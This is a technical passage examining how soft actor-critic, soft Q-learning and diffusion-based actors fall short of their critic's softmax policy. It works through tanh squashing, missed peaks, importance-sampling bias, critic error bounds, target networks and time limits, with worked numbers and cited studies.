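An actor that matches the right-hand peak exactly has twice the softmax's density at nearly every action it samples, so its KL divergence from the softmax is log 2, or about 0.69 nats. At the missed peak, one unit away, its log-density is 1² / (2 × 0.1²) = 50 nats lower than at its own peak. An observer who read the actor's distribution as a softmax at temperature 0.2 would infer that passing on the right is worth 0.2 × 50 = 10 more than passing on the left, when the two are worth the same. Fitting a Gaussian to a large record of the agent's actions would give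 the observer the same figure.

The penalty for this large mistake is small because SAC's divergence averages over the actor's own actions, which never come near the missed peak. The reverse divergence, of the softmax from the actor, averages over both peaks and is about 24 nats.

Checking the actor against its own critic can miss the error too. If the actor matches the Boltzmann policy perfectly, the Q-value minus alpha times the log-probability is the same for every action. Here it is also the same for practically every action the actor samples, because the actor's density at those actions is always twice the Boltzmann policy's. To find the missing peak, a researcher has to evaluate the critic at actions the actor doesn't take.

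An actor can also end up between the peaks. The best Gaussian centered at 0 has a standard deviation of 0.42 and a divergence of about 3.3 nats, far worse than the one-peak fit. But any small change to its mean or width raises the divergence, so gradient descent could leave an actor there. Its most likely action would be 0, which steers straight at the obstacle and has a soft Q-value about 2.4 below either peak at temperature 0.2.

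Campo, Chen and colleagues (2020) mention in passing in *Band-limited Soft Actor Critic Model* that SAC similarly settled on low-value products between groups of high-value ones in their own recommendation systems. They give no data for this, but they offer a mechanism. The actor's loss averages the critic's values over the width of the Gaussian, which blurs nearby peaks together. They estimate that features of the critic spaced closer than about four standard deviations have little influence. By the Gaussian averaging formula, a regular ripple with that spacing keeps about 29% of its height.

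More flexible actors, such as diffusion policies, can represent both peaks.

### How tanh changes the density

Squashing turns the Gaussian into a different distribution, and SAC needs its density to compute the loss. Near a point u, tanh shrinks a small interval by a factor of 1 − tanh²(u), which equals 1 − a². The interval still holds the same probability, so the density rises by the inverse of that factor:

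log π(a) = log N(u; mu, sigma²) − log(1 − a²)

N is the Gaussian density, and the correction is a sum over all action dimensions. An observer who left out the correction would understate the log-density of an action at 0.9 by 1.66 nats relative to one at 0. At temperature 0.2, the observer would undervalue the action by 0.33.

*Soft Actor-Critic* accounts for squashing by including the correction in its loss, but squashing still changes which softmax distributions the actor can match. In the quadratic problems above, the actor can no longer match the softmax distribution exactly, because a squashed Gaussian isn't Gaussian in the action itself. But a squashed Gaussian can come within about 0.01 nats of a uniform distribution over the allowed range, with mu at 0 and sigma at about 0.86.

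The correction also moves the most likely action. Setting the slope of the log-density to zero gives u = mu + 2 sigma² tanh(u), which puts the peak farther from zero than mu. With a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the squashed mean is tanh(1) = 0.76, but the most likely action is 0.90, where the density is 1.4 times as high. If mu is 0 and sigma exceeds about 0.71, the squashed distribution has two peaks, one toward each limit, but they mirror each other and so can't represent an arbitrary pair of good actions.

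Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Soft Actor-Critic in High-Dimensional Action Spaces*, tested whether this shift affects performance. At test time, the agent normally acts on the squashed mean. Their corrected version searches about 5,000 candidate values in each dimension for the most likely action. They compared the two on four simulated humanoid tasks from HumanoidBench, each with 61 action dimensions. The tasks were lifting a barbell, turning cubes in the hands, and two versions of arranging items on shelves. Each comparison used five random seeds and up to 10 million steps.

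Their charts show the corrected version earning more reward on all four tasks, but the text gives no numbers. They argue that the distortion builds up across dimensions. If all 61 dimensions had the mean and standard deviation in the example above, the log density would be about 21 nats lower at the squashed mean than at the peak.

There is good reason to expect the correction to help, because if the actor matched the softmax exactly, its most likely action would also have the highest soft Q-value. This reasoning can fail when the actor is imperfect. For example, when the critic rates every action equally, the best-fitting squashed Gaussian still has slight peaks near −0.85 and 0.85, so the corrected rule would pick one of these fairly extreme actions even though the critic doesn't favor it. The experiment also can't show that squashing distorts what SAC learns, since Chen and colleagues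 describe their correction as changing action selection at inference, not the training loss.

### Saturated actions

Tanh is nearly flat far from zero, so changing u there barely changes the action. This weakens the signal the actor receives from the critic. In *Beyond Distributions*, Lin (2025) measured how often u falls in this flat region by sampling values of u from a SAC policy, mainly between 800,000 and 1 million training steps. For 46.4% of the samples, the slope of tanh was below 0.05, so the action was above 0.975 or below −0.975.

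The task behind this figure is somewhat unclear. Lin doesn't name it in the appendix. In the introduction, Lin links the same chart to HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, but describes the result as about 40% of training steps rather than a share of samples. Lin also doesn't say how many training runs the figure covers.

Saturation may also be correct. If the best action is to push a motor as hard as possible, the softmax itself puts most of its probability near the limit. At the actor's optimum, the critic's slope, weakened by tanh, balances the entropy bonus, which pulls the policy toward the center. At temperature 0.2, roughly the value Lin reports, a narrow policy stays at 0.975 only if the critic's value rises by about 7.8 per unit of action. Slopes that steep are plausible in tasks with large rewards.

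An actor with a badly placed mean in the flat region would correct it slowly, so actor error could persist there, but the 46.4% figure doesn't measure that error. Lin adds that the entropy bonus prevents complete saturation and that SAC remains highly successful in practice.

### Actors without tanh

Removing tanh from SAC can make it perform much worse. In *Co-Adaptation of Algorithmic and Implementational Innovations in Inference-based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Furuta, Kozuno and colleagues (2021) replaced tanh with a penalty for means outside the allowed range and tested both versions on six standard simulated movement tasks.

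| Task | SAC with tanh | SAC without tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3013 ± 602 | 6 ± 10 |
| Walker2d | 5820 ± 411 | diverged |
| HalfCheetah | 15254 ± 751 | diverged |
| Ant | 5532 ± 1266 | diverged |
| Humanoid | 8081 ± 1149 | 108 ± 82, with numerical errors |
| Swimmer | 114 ± 21 | 28 ± 11 |

Furuta and colleagues suggest that the entropy bonus drove the Gaussian to spread without limit. Each doubling of a Gaussian's standard deviation adds 0.69 nats of entropy, so its entropy has no upper bound, but tanh squashing caps the total at 0.69 nats per dimension. Advantage-weighted regression, which lacks SAC's entropy bonus, scored higher without tanh on all six tasks, which fits this explanation.

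Lin replaces the Gaussian with Geometric Action Control, which blends a learned direction with a random one and rescales the result to a fixed length. Lin reports that it scored 37.6% higher than SAC on Ant. But its action density has no closed form, and its loss uses a learned concentration parameter instead of the entropy term. An observer couldn't read log-probabilities from the actor, and would have little reason to expect a softmax even after perfect training.

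*FastDSAC* (Lu, Dun and colleagues, 2026) returns to a plain diagonal Gaussian for training humanoid robots in many parallel simulations. It drops tanh because tanh weakens gradients near the limits and its density correction can cause numerical problems. Unlike the version that failed in 2021, this one restricts both the mean and the standard deviation, which may be why it remains stable.

FastDSAC uses tanh only when the critic estimates the value of the next state. The tanh keeps the next action within a small distance c of the actor's mean, and the entropy term is computed from this much narrower distribution. The default c is 0.001, which lowers the entropy by at least 6.9 nats per dimension. The agent still samples from the full Gaussian when it acts. The critic therefore estimates the value of a nearly deterministic policy that the agent doesn't follow, and the critic's softmax differs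 from the soft-optimal policy even if the actor fits that softmax perfectly.

Lu and colleagues also added this narrowing to ordinary SAC and compared the result with plain Gaussian and tanh-squashed versions. The narrowed version earned the most reward at walking on both flat and rough ground, across three runs each. They measured only reward, so the comparison doesn't show which of the three actors came closest to the softmax of its critic.

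## Sampling networks, diffusion policies and discrete softmax policies

A Gaussian actor deviates from the Boltzmann policy because it has to approximate a softmax over continuous actions. When there are only a few discrete actions, a soft Q-learning agent can compute the softmax of its critic exactly. Actor error is then zero, so any distance from the soft-optimal policy comes from critic error.

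The discrete version of SAC still trains a separate actor network. Its last layer can represent any softmax, so the shape of the distribution causes no error, but the actor can lag behind the critic. Suppose that at temperature 0.5 the critic's estimate of the gap between two actions rises from 0.5 to 1. The softmax of the critic's values then raises the better action's probability from 73% to 88%. An actor that hasn't updated yet still gives that action 73%, so its KL divergence from the new softmax is 0.08 nats, and an observer would infer the old gap of 0.5.

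The direct calculation becomes impractical when there are many combinations of actions. Six joints with ten settings each already give a million.

### Estimating the soft value from samples

With continuous actions, SQL has to approximate two things: the soft value of the next state, which is now an integral, and the choice of action itself. It estimates the soft value by importance sampling:

V(s) = alpha × log(average of exp(Q(s, a) / alpha) / q(a))

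The average is over actions drawn from a known distribution q, and dividing by q(a) corrects for drawing some actions more often than others. Haarnoja and colleagues used 50 samples in their 2017 experiments.

The average is unbiased, but its logarithm tends to be too low. The logarithm is concave, so underestimating the average lowers the logarithm more than an equally large overestimate raises it. Suppose alpha is 1 and each sampled term is 1 or 9 with equal probability. The true soft value is log 5, or 1.61. The estimate averages 1.10 with one sample, 1.35 with two and about 1.60 with 50.

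The bias is larger when q is a poor match for the softmax. In one dimension, if the softmax has a standard deviation of 0.1 and q is uniform between −1 and 1, the estimate from 50 samples is on average about 0.05 × alpha too low. In six dimensions, only about one in 300 batches of 50 samples would contain at least one action within two standard deviations of the peak in every dimension.

Uniform sampling gives the largest bias in states that require precise actions, so an SQL agent trained this way would avoid those states more than the soft-optimal policy does. If the bias were the same in every state of a task that never ends, all Q-values would fall equally and the policy wouldn't change.

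Haarnoja and colleagues recommend using the current policy as the sampling distribution q and call the resulting estimate unbiased. This is correct if the policy matches the softmax exactly, because every term then equals exp(V / alpha) and one sample is enough. If the policy misses one of two equal peaks, nearly every batch of samples misses it too, and the estimate of V is about 0.69 × alpha too low.

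This choice of q also requires the sampler's density. Haarnoja and colleagues compute it from how the sampling network stretches or compresses its input noise, which works only if the noise and the action have the same number of dimensions. The calculation usually fails early in training, so they suggest starting with uniform samples and switching later.

### Stein variational gradient descent

To choose actions, SQL trains a sampling network that takes the state and some random noise and outputs an action. Its output distribution can have several peaks. Like the SAC actor, it aims to reduce its KL divergence from the critic's softmax, but it does so through Stein variational gradient descent (SVGD), which works out how to move a group of sampled actions. Each action a moves in this direction:

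average over samples b of [k(b, a) × slope of Q at b + alpha × slope of k(b, a) with respect to b]

Here k(b, a) is exp(−distance² / h), so nearby samples count most. The first term moves samples toward higher Q-values, and the second pushes them apart. The algorithm then adjusts the network to move its outputs in these directions. Haarnoja and colleagues used 32 samples per update in most experiments and reset the width h according to how spread out the samples were.

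For example, if a critic's softmax at temperature 0.2 is a Gaussian with standard deviation 0.1, and h = 0.1, two samples settle at −0.092 and 0.092, where attraction and repulsion balance. Without the repulsion, both would move to 0, the best action. Haarnoja and colleagues point out that the update would then resemble deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), an algorithm whose actor outputs a single action.

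They also cite a proof that SVGD samplers can converge to an accurate approximation of the target. A finite network trained on 32 samples at a time has no such guarantee, and later researchers have found the method hard to scale to actions with many dimensions.

Haarnoja and colleagues added random noise to the SQL agent's sampled actions during training to improve exploration. The noise had a long-run standard deviation of more than 0.5 and was correlated from one step to the next. Actions recorded during training would therefore not follow the critic's softmax even if the sampler's output did.

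### The four-goal experiment

In 2017, Haarnoja and colleagues tested whether SQL could learn a policy with several peaks. The agent was a point on a plane that started at the center of four symmetrically placed goals. Rewards were highest at the goals, and the temperature was 10. By symmetry, a soft-optimal agent should head for each goal a quarter of the time.

The trained agent's plotted paths reached all four goals, while a DDPG agent always went to the same one. Haarnoja and colleagues also plotted sampled actions over the critic's values in three states. In a state between two goals, the critic's values had two peaks, and the samples fell on both.

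This was good evidence that SQL could represent several peaks, which a single Gaussian can't do. But they judged the match by eye and didn't report a divergence or how often the agent chose each goal. A split of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% would also have produced paths to all four goals. That split is only 0.11 nats from an even one, but at temperature 10, an observer would infer from it that the most popular goal was worth 13.9 more than the least popular.

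A second set of plots showed the paths of a simulated four-legged robot rewarded for speed in any direction. The paths were more concentrated at lower temperatures, as expected, but this comparison was also visual.

### How diffusion actors reach the softmax

Later researchers replaced SQL's sampling network with diffusion models, which turn random noise into an action through a series of small steps. At each step, a network estimates the score, the slope of the log-density at the current noise level. The actor moves the action along that slope and usually adds a little noise. Enough steps can turn a Gaussian into a distribution with several peaks.

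For actions without added noise, the score of the softmax is the gradient of Q with respect to the action, divided by alpha, so the actor doesn't need the softmax's normalizing constant. The scores at higher noise levels are harder to find. Image generators learn them from clean images, but an agent has no actions drawn from the softmax to learn from, only a critic that can evaluate any action. *Score-Calibrated Flow for Sampling from Unnormalized Densities* (2026) and *Reverse Flow Matching* (2026) address this problem with the same Boltzmann distribution as their target.

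### Diffusion Q-Sampling

*Sampling from Energy-based Policies using Diffusion* (Jain, Akhound-Sadegh and Ravanbakhsh, 2024) estimates the missing scores directly. Its method, Diffusion Q-Sampling (DQS), adds noise to a stored action, draws several actions near the result and evaluates each with the critic. The score network is trained to match the gradient of the log of the summed exponentials of these values. Because this is again the logarithm of a sum over a finite sample, using few samples biases the target.

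DQS has no entropy bound because its critic leaves out entropy. The critic estimates the expected ordinary reward under the agent's own policy, and the actor samples from the softmax of that estimate. Perfect training would therefore give the variant that Chan and colleagues use rather than the soft-optimal policy. In the L/R task, a perfect DQS agent would pick R half the time, compared with 80% for a soft-optimal agent. Computing the actor's density is possible but takes a lot of computation, which is one reason Jain and colleagues set the temperature by hand.

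The DQS paper measured fidelity using an agent that moved around a plane for 100 steps, with a reward equal to the log-likelihood of its position under a mixture of 40 Gaussians. It compared the agent's final positions with samples from the mixture using maximum mean discrepancy, which is near zero when two sets of samples have similar distributions. DQS covered most of the 40 peaks and had a lower discrepancy than SAC with a Gaussian actor.

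The test shows that a diffusion actor can keep choosing among many options while its critic is still changing, but it doesn't show how closely those choices match the critic's softmax. Jain and colleagues distinguish between sampling each action from a Boltzmann distribution and sampling final states from one. Even actions that matched the softmax perfectly might not reproduce the mixture of final positions.

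In a maze with two goals, DQS reached both, while SAC reached only one. But DQS finished training at a temperature of 1 and SAC tuned its own, so the two agents may have had different target distributions.

### DIME

*DIME* (Celik, Li and colleagues, 2025) keeps entropy in the critic. Its actor turns noise into an action through a series of denoising steps. A second process starts from the critic's softmax and gradually adds noise. Training minimizes the KL divergence between the two processes over whole paths, including every intermediate step.

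The action's own density is intractable because many different paths can end at the same action. The path divergence avoids the problem by splitting into two parts:

path divergence = actor error in nats + mismatch in the intermediate steps

Neither part can be negative, so the path divergence is an upper limit on the actor's divergence from the softmax. A path divergence of 0.5 nats could mean an actor divergence anywhere from 0 to 0.5 nats. The path divergence is also hard to obtain. *Diffusion-Augmented Markov Decision Processes for Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that samples give it only up to a constant, the log of the softmax's normalizing constant. Training doesn't require this constant, but measuring fidelity would require estimating it.

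DIME also replaces the entropy bonus in the critic with a lower bound:

entropy ≥ average of log(noising probability of the intermediate steps, given the action / denoising probability of the whole path)

The bound falls short of the true entropy by the mismatch in the intermediate steps, so it is exact when denoising perfectly reverses noising. A loose bound makes the critic undervalue future randomness. If the bound understated the entropy of the final choice in the L/R task by 0.3 nats, the agent would pick R 75% of the time instead of 80%. DIME can also use this bound to tune its temperature.

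Celik and colleagues prove that an idealized version of their method with finitely many actions converges to the policy that is best under their bounded objective among those the diffusion actor can represent. Their main experiments measure return or success, not how far the sampled actions are from the softmax.

### Adjoint matching

Training DIME requires passing gradients back through every denoising step. Thilges, Celik and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Scalable Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Policies via Adjoint Matching*. In their method, AMDP, each path starts at zero and moves randomly, with a push from the network at each step. Training compares the push at intermediate points with the slope of Q divided by alpha at the path's final action, scaled by the noise level. The algorithm gets the intermediate points from a simple formula, so it doesn't have to store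 or replay whole paths.

If the critic doesn't change, this training has only one fixed point, where the actor's actions follow the critic's softmax exactly. This is a stronger result than Gaussian actors have, but it assumes that the network can represent the ideal push and that the steps are small enough. AMDP also limits how far each update can move the actor. The limit doesn't change the fixed point, but it could make the actor slower to follow a changing critic.

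The density of AMDP's actions is intractable too, so the critic again uses a lower bound on entropy. With the squashing function that Thilges and colleagues chose, the bound is simple:

entropy ≥ number of action dimensions × log 2 − average effort

Effort is half the squared push, summed along the path. The bound is exact when there is no push, which makes the actions uniform over the allowed range. It is also exact at the ideal solution, because the ideal push changes where paths end but not how they reach a given endpoint. Between these two cases, the critic undercounts the agent's entropy. The main experiments, like DIME's, measure return.

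### Actors that avoid the density

*Direct Soft-Policy Sampling via Langevin Dynamics* (2026) removes the actor network. Its algorithm repeatedly moves an action up the critic's slope and adds noise, which the paper presents as sampling from the exact Boltzmann distribution. Thilges and colleagues object that Langevin methods in general reach that distribution only after infinitely many steps. The objection matters most when the distribution has several peaks. In the earlier example of a car that could pass an obstacle on either side, the softmax's density midway between the two peaks is less than a hundred-thousandth of its density at either one. A short run would rarely cross from one peak to the other, so how often the car went left or right would depend mostly on where the runs started.

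*Wasserstein Proximal Policy Gradient* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) moves the actor's actions toward higher Q-values, penalizes large moves, and then adds Gaussian noise in place of an explicit entropy term. The proof covers continuous actions and uses a distance based on how far actions would have to move to turn the agent's distribution into the soft-optimal one. In the idealized algorithm, a combined measure of this distance and the shortfall in the entropy-regularized objective shrinks by a factor of gamma each round, down to a floor set by critic error. The proof assumes exact updates, which a neural network can only approximate, and the main experiments again report only return.

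### Whether higher return shows a closer match

Flexible actors often earn more reward. Celik and colleagues tested DIME on 13 difficult control tasks, with ten random seeds each, and it beat the other diffusion methods on all 13 and the leading Gaussian methods on ten. AMDP matched or beat strong competitors across most of 63 simulated environments, with its clearest advantage on the most complex humanoid tasks. DQS had more mixed results, as seen in these mean scores after 250,000 steps. DACER is another diffusion method.

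| Task | DQS | SAC | DACER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a small target | 974 ± 2 | 666 ± 230 | 822 ± 134 |
| Two-legged running | 679 ± 39 | 569 ± 50 | 602 ± 61 |
| Spinning an object | 835 ± 61 | 854 ± 32 | 487 ± 68 |
| Four-legged running | 278 ± 66 | 309 ± 217 | 467 ± 170 |
| One-legged hopping | 0.7 ± 0.1 | 56 ± 61 | 24 ± 26 |

Higher return plausibly reflects a closer match. For a fixed critic, the value an actor loses in each state is alpha times its KL divergence from the softmax, so a better fit improves the objective. Celik and colleagues also replaced DIME's diffusion actor with a Gaussian and left the rest of the implementation unchanged. The diffusion actor reached a higher return on a humanoid running task and learned faster on a simulated dog.

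This argument is weak because the effect is small. When Celik and colleagues tried a range of fixed temperatures on the dog task, 0.001 worked best. At that temperature and a discount factor of 0.99, an actor one nat from the softmax in every state loses only 0.1 in total value. Scores on tasks like these can reach the hundreds, so the loss would be too small to notice.

Better exploration, the explanation Celik and colleagues give, is more likely. In an early SQL experiment, for example, a simulated snake earned reward for swimming in either direction, with a large bonus beyond a finish line in front of it. Every SQL run tried both directions, found the bonus and then settled on swimming forward, while 20% of DDPG runs settled on swimming backward. Trying both directions helped the SQL agents find the better option, but the higher return is weak evidence of how closely their final action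 probabilities matched a softmax.

Return can also rise when an agent departs from the softmax. On humanoid movement tasks, Thilges and colleagues had AMDP draw 16 actions at test time and take the one its critic rated highest. This raised its return above that of every competing method. But if the softmax gave the worse of two actions a probability of 27%, the agent would take that action less than once in a billion choices.

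The DQS scores are hard to reconcile with the idea that return tracks fidelity, because DQS was the best of the three methods at reaching a target but almost completely failed at hopping. According to Celik and colleagues, DACER trains its actor only to raise expected Q-values and then adds Gaussian noise, yet it did best at four-legged running.

A direct test is practical when actions have only one or two dimensions. A researcher can evaluate the trained critic at 100 points per dimension, compute its softmax on that grid and compare it with a large sample of the actor's actions. The grid requires 10,000 evaluations per state for two dimensions and would require a trillion for six.

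## Critic error and unfinished training

The critic's values would be exact only after long training on data that covered every state and action. In practice, training stops earlier and the data has gaps. The resulting value errors carry over into the agent's action probabilities, even if the actor matches the critic's softmax perfectly.

### How value errors change the probabilities

Suppose that in some state each of the critic's Q-values is within ε of the true soft-optimal value. In an action's log-probability, (Q − V) / alpha, Q is then off by at most ε, and so is the softened maximum V, as in the 2017 convergence proof by Haarnoja and colleagues. The two errors can add up, which gives this bound:

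error in log-probability ≤ 2ε / alpha

If ε is 0.1 and alpha is 0.2, the bound is 1 nat, so a probability can be wrong by a factor of up to e, or about 2.7.

The ratio of an action's learned probability to its target probability comes closest to the bound when the action is rare. If the critic overestimates one action by 0.1 and underestimates the rest by 0.1, that action gets a probability of 2.7% when it should have 1%, or 73% when it should have 50%. The first error is larger as a ratio, but the policy's KL divergence from the target is only 0.01 nats in that case, compared with 0.11 in the second.

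Errors shared by all actions in a state cancel in the softmax, so a critic whose values are all between 49.9 and 50.1 too high has the same 1-nat bound as one whose values are within 0.1 of the truth. Farrahi and Mahmood (2025), in *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic*, use a similar shift in their version of SAC, which subtracts a running estimate of the average reward from every reward. In a task that never ends, with an average reward of 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, this lowers every Q-value by 100 and leaves the softmax unchanged. Subtracting the average reward also made the agent's performance less sensitive to the discount factor.

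The critic has to get the differences between actions' values right. Kleuker, Ponse and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms*, point out that these differences can be small compared with the values themselves, which makes them hard for an approximate critic to resolve. If the values are around 100, a critic accurate to 1% has an ε of 1. At temperature 0.2, the bound is then 10 nats, a factor of about 22,000.

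An error that cancels in one state can still distort the policy in the state before it. If the critic overestimates every action in some state by 5, the agent acts normally in that state. But one step earlier, with a discount factor of 0.99, the critic overestimates the action that leads there by 4.95. This effect is probably smaller in robot control with short time steps, where all the available actions lead to similar states.

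Low temperatures magnify the effect of value errors on the action probabilities, but an observer who knew the exact probabilities and the temperature, alpha, could undo this. Multiplying the log-ratio of two actions' probabilities by alpha recovers the difference between the critic's values for those actions. If each value is off by at most ε, the difference is off by at most 2ε at any temperature.

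### How long exact iteration takes

Each sweep of soft Q-iteration multiplies the largest error by at most the discount factor, gamma. Cutting the error a thousandfold therefore takes at most log(1000) / −log(gamma) sweeps, rounded up, which is 66 sweeps at a discount factor of 0.9, 688 at 0.99 and 6,905 at 0.999.

If the initial error is 100, 688 sweeps guarantee an error of at most 0.1, which at temperature 0.2 still allows action probabilities to be off by a factor of e. Getting every log-probability within 0.1 nats takes 917 sweeps. Lowering the temperature tenfold adds only about 229 more, so exact iteration still works well at low temperatures.

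A developer can use the Bellman residual, which is how much one more sweep would change the values, to bound the error when it can't be observed directly. If the largest residual is δ, the largest error is at most δ / (1 − gamma), or 100 times δ at a discount factor of 0.99. With a largest residual of 0.01, the error could therefore be as large as 1 in the values and, at temperature 0.2, 10 nats in a log-probability.

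SAC trains its critic to reduce the average squared residual over the replay buffer, computing the residual with the current policy. A low critic loss is therefore an even weaker guarantee, because the residual could be large for transitions that the buffer rarely contains, and the current policy may be far from soft-optimal.

### Learning from samples

An agent that learns from experience can't update every state-action pair equally often. Jeong and Lee (2024), in *Finite-Time Error Analysis of Soft Q-Learning*, bound the expected error of soft Q-learning in a table with a constant step size, which is the fraction of the way that each update moves a value toward its target. The effect of the initial error shrinks with each update at a rate set by this factor:

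1 − step size × d_min × (1 − gamma)

Here d_min is the least-visited pair's share of the updates. With a step size of 0.1, a d_min of 1% and a discount factor of 0.99, the factor is 0.99999, so a thousandfold reduction takes about 690,000 updates. If the least-visited pair gets one update in 10,000, the same reduction takes about 69 million. That pair can slow the guaranteed error reduction for the whole table, because its errors can spread to the states that lead to it.

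A constant step size also leaves some permanent error, because each new sample keeps disturbing the values. In the bound, this error shrinks with the square root of the step size. But the bound is extremely loose. Jeong and Lee tested it on a task with two states and two actions, a discount factor of 0.9 and, in one set of runs, a step size of 0.001. For those settings, the permanent part of the bound is at least 587, although no true value in the task can exceed 10. The analysis is therefore more useful for showing what slows learning than for estimating how wrong a trained critic is.

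Jeong and Lee also measure error against the ordinary Q*, so a critic with perfect soft values would still count as wrong. With two actions, a temperature of 0.2 and a discount factor of 0.99, soft Q-values can exceed ordinary ones by up to 13.7. The distance from the soft values should decay at the same rate, since the soft Bellman update shrinks errors just as fast as the ordinary one, but their theorem doesn't cover this. The theorem also assumes independent samples from a fixed behavior policy, whereas an SQL agent's behavior changes as it learns.

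They also analyze a version of the algorithm that values states as Chan and colleagues do, without an entropy bonus. This update doesn't always bring two different value estimates closer together, and it can have more than one fixed point. Longer training therefore may not lead to a single predictable policy, whereas it does for the soft-optimal version.

Jeong and Lee cite an earlier proof that a form of soft Q-learning with neural networks converges globally. The proof requires stricter assumptions and applies to a version of the algorithm with added projection and averaging steps.

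### Gradient steps and target networks

In their 2017 soft Q-learning experiments, Haarnoja and colleagues took one gradient step per time step, using a batch of 64 records from a replay buffer of one million. At that rate, training uses each record about 64 times on average before newer experience replaces it.

Stopping training early can bias the critic in either direction. No policy has soft Q-values above the soft-optimal ones, so a critic that accurately evaluates an unfinished policy has values that are too low or, at best, correct. If the evaluation is also unfinished, the direction of the bias depends on the starting values and the rewards. With exact sweeps that start from zero, the values rise toward the solution if all rewards are positive and the entropy bonus can't be negative. They fall toward it if every step has a penalty larger than the entropy bonus, and actions that the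 agent hasn't tried then look better than those it has. Neural networks probably show the same tendency, but they also generalize between actions, which can hide or reverse it.

Target networks slow the process further. They estimate the next state's value in the critic's target, because if the network being trained did this, every update would also move the target. In SAC, Haarnoja and colleagues use a second copy of the critic whose weights are a moving average of the critic's recent weights. Kleuker and colleagues instead copy the critic's current weights into the target network after a fixed number of critic updates, which worked better in their implementation.

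If the copy of the critic used to compute targets moves 0.5% of the way toward the critic at each update, and the discount factor is 0.99, reducing the error a thousandfold would take about 138,000 updates, even for a tabular critic that fitted its targets perfectly every time. The lag makes the targets too low while values are rising and too high while they are falling. In a table, this bias disappears at convergence because the copy and the critic then agree, so it matters mainly for agents that are still learning.

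### Missing data and the minimum of two critics

Replay data from older policies doesn't in itself bias SAC's critic. As Kleuker and colleagues explain, the one-step target is valid for a transition generated by any policy, because the current policy affects the target only through its actions in the next state. But where the buffer has few examples of an action, the critic has to extrapolate from other actions and states, and it could overestimate or underestimate the action's value.

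The actor can turn such errors into a consistent upward bias, because it moves toward actions that the critic rates highly, including ones that the critic overrates. Suppose that two actions are equally good, and that the critic's error for each is independently +0.5 or −0.5. At temperature 0.2, an actor that matches the critic's softmax overestimates the state's value by 0.18 on average. If this happened in every state at a discount factor of 0.99, Q-values would end up about 18 too high. When the errors average zero, the bias is provably upward because the softened maximum is a convex function of the Q-values. But much of the bias would be common to all actions and so wouldn't affect the policy.

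SAC's second critic works against this bias. If two critics have independent, normally distributed errors that average zero, the lower of their estimates for an action is on average 0.56 standard deviations too low. An equal bias for all actions would matter little, but critics usually disagree more about actions with less data. If the standard deviation is 0.1 for a common action and 1 for a rare one, taking the minimum lowers the rare action's value by about 0.5 more. At temperature 0.2, this reduces the rare action's odds relative to the common one by a factor of about 13.

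The calculation only partly applies to real agents. The two critics learn from the same data, so their errors tend to be similar, which makes the downward bias smaller. If both overrate an untried action by the same amount, taking the minimum leaves the overestimate unchanged. The net bias in a trained agent could be upward or downward, depending on whether the actor's preference for overrated actions raises the estimates more than taking the minimum lowers them.

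The choice also varies between implementations. Kleuker and colleagues use the minimum for continuous actions but the mean for discrete ones, in both the critic's target and the actor's loss. A discrete agent trained this way avoids the downward bias of the minimum but keeps any upward bias from the actor's choices.

### Time limits

Many simulations stop after a fixed number of steps even though the task has not ended. If the algorithm treats this cutoff as a true ending, it gives the next state a value of zero. This pushes the critic's values down when future rewards are positive and up when they are negative.

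For example, if every step earns a reward of 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, the true value without a time limit is 100. A critic that can't observe the elapsed time learns a value of about 91 if episodes stop after 1,000 steps, or 34 if they stop after 50. If every state is equally likely to come just before a cutoff, the error is the same everywhere and cancels in the softmax. But if the agent usually reaches certain states late in an episode, the critic will undervalue actions that lead to them.

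Farrahi and Mahmood avoid the error by continuing to estimate the next state's value when time runs out, as do Kleuker and colleagues. An observer who models the task without a time limit would want an agent trained this way. If the deadline were a real part of the task, the soft-optimal policy would depend on the time remaining, and both the agent and the observer's model would need to account for it.

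### Six alternative critics

Kleuker and colleagues tested whether changing the critic improves SAC. They compared the standard algorithm with six variants and two other algorithms, PPO and PQN, in about 27,000 training runs on seven tasks with discrete actions and seven with continuous ones. For each task, they drew about 64 random combinations of settings instead of tuning each algorithm, and trained three or five agents with each combination.

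Two of the variants learn from single replayed steps, as standard SAC does, but their networks represent advantages. An advantage is the difference between an action's Q-value and the policy's average Q-value in that state. The other four variants use multi-step targets, which combine the rewards from several successive steps with later value estimates. Two of these use λ-returns and learn Q-values, while the other two use GAE, learning state values and computing advantages from them. Each pair has one version that uses only fresh experience and one that replays stored sequences.

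| Variant | Training data | Result on continuous tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage critic | Single replayed steps | Lower best score than SAC |
| Dueling critic (value plus advantage) | Single replayed steps | Similar best score to SAC, but harder to tune |
| λ-return critic | Fresh sequences | More settings work well than with SAC |
| λ-return critic with replay | Replayed sequences | Highest best score, and the most settings that work well |
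| GAE critic | Fresh sequences | Much lower best score than its replay version |
| GAE critic with replay | Replayed sequences | Second-highest best score, but harder to tune than SAC |

No variant improved on SAC for discrete actions.

The study measured return and how strongly it depended on the settings. It didn't compare the critics' values with true soft values or the actors with any softmax, so its results don't show which critic is more accurate. Since representing advantages directly didn't help, Kleuker and colleagues infer that fitting the overall level of a state's value isn't what limits SAC's critic in their experiments.

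That reading is reasonable, but the comparison doesn't test it cleanly because both advantage variants use a single critic where SAC uses two. The plain advantage critic also learns its state values from the actions stored in the buffer, so it estimates the value of older behavior instead of the current policy.

The best variant shows why return is a poor guide to critic accuracy. Replayed sequences contain actions that older policies chose, and Kleuker and colleagues deliberately did not correct for this. The multi-step targets are therefore biased, probably downward if older policies were worse, yet the agents earned more reward. Some other error may also have shrunk, since multi-step targets rely less on the critic's own estimates. But the replay variants also used larger batches and a different update schedule, so the study can't separate these effects.

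The temperature in the training log would also mislead an observer of the GAE variants, which divide the advantages by their standard deviation within each batch before updating the actor. If the logged temperature, alpha, is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 5, the actor moves toward a softmax of the original advantages at temperature 1.

To measure the critic's accuracy directly, a researcher could start an agent many times from the same state with the same first action, add up the discounted rewards and entropy bonuses in each run, and compare the average total with the critic's value. If the totals have a standard deviation of 10, estimating the gap between two actions with a standard error of 0.1 takes 20,000 independent runs for each action. The result would show how well the critic evaluates the current policy, but not how far its values are from the soft-optimal ones.

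### Half-trained agents

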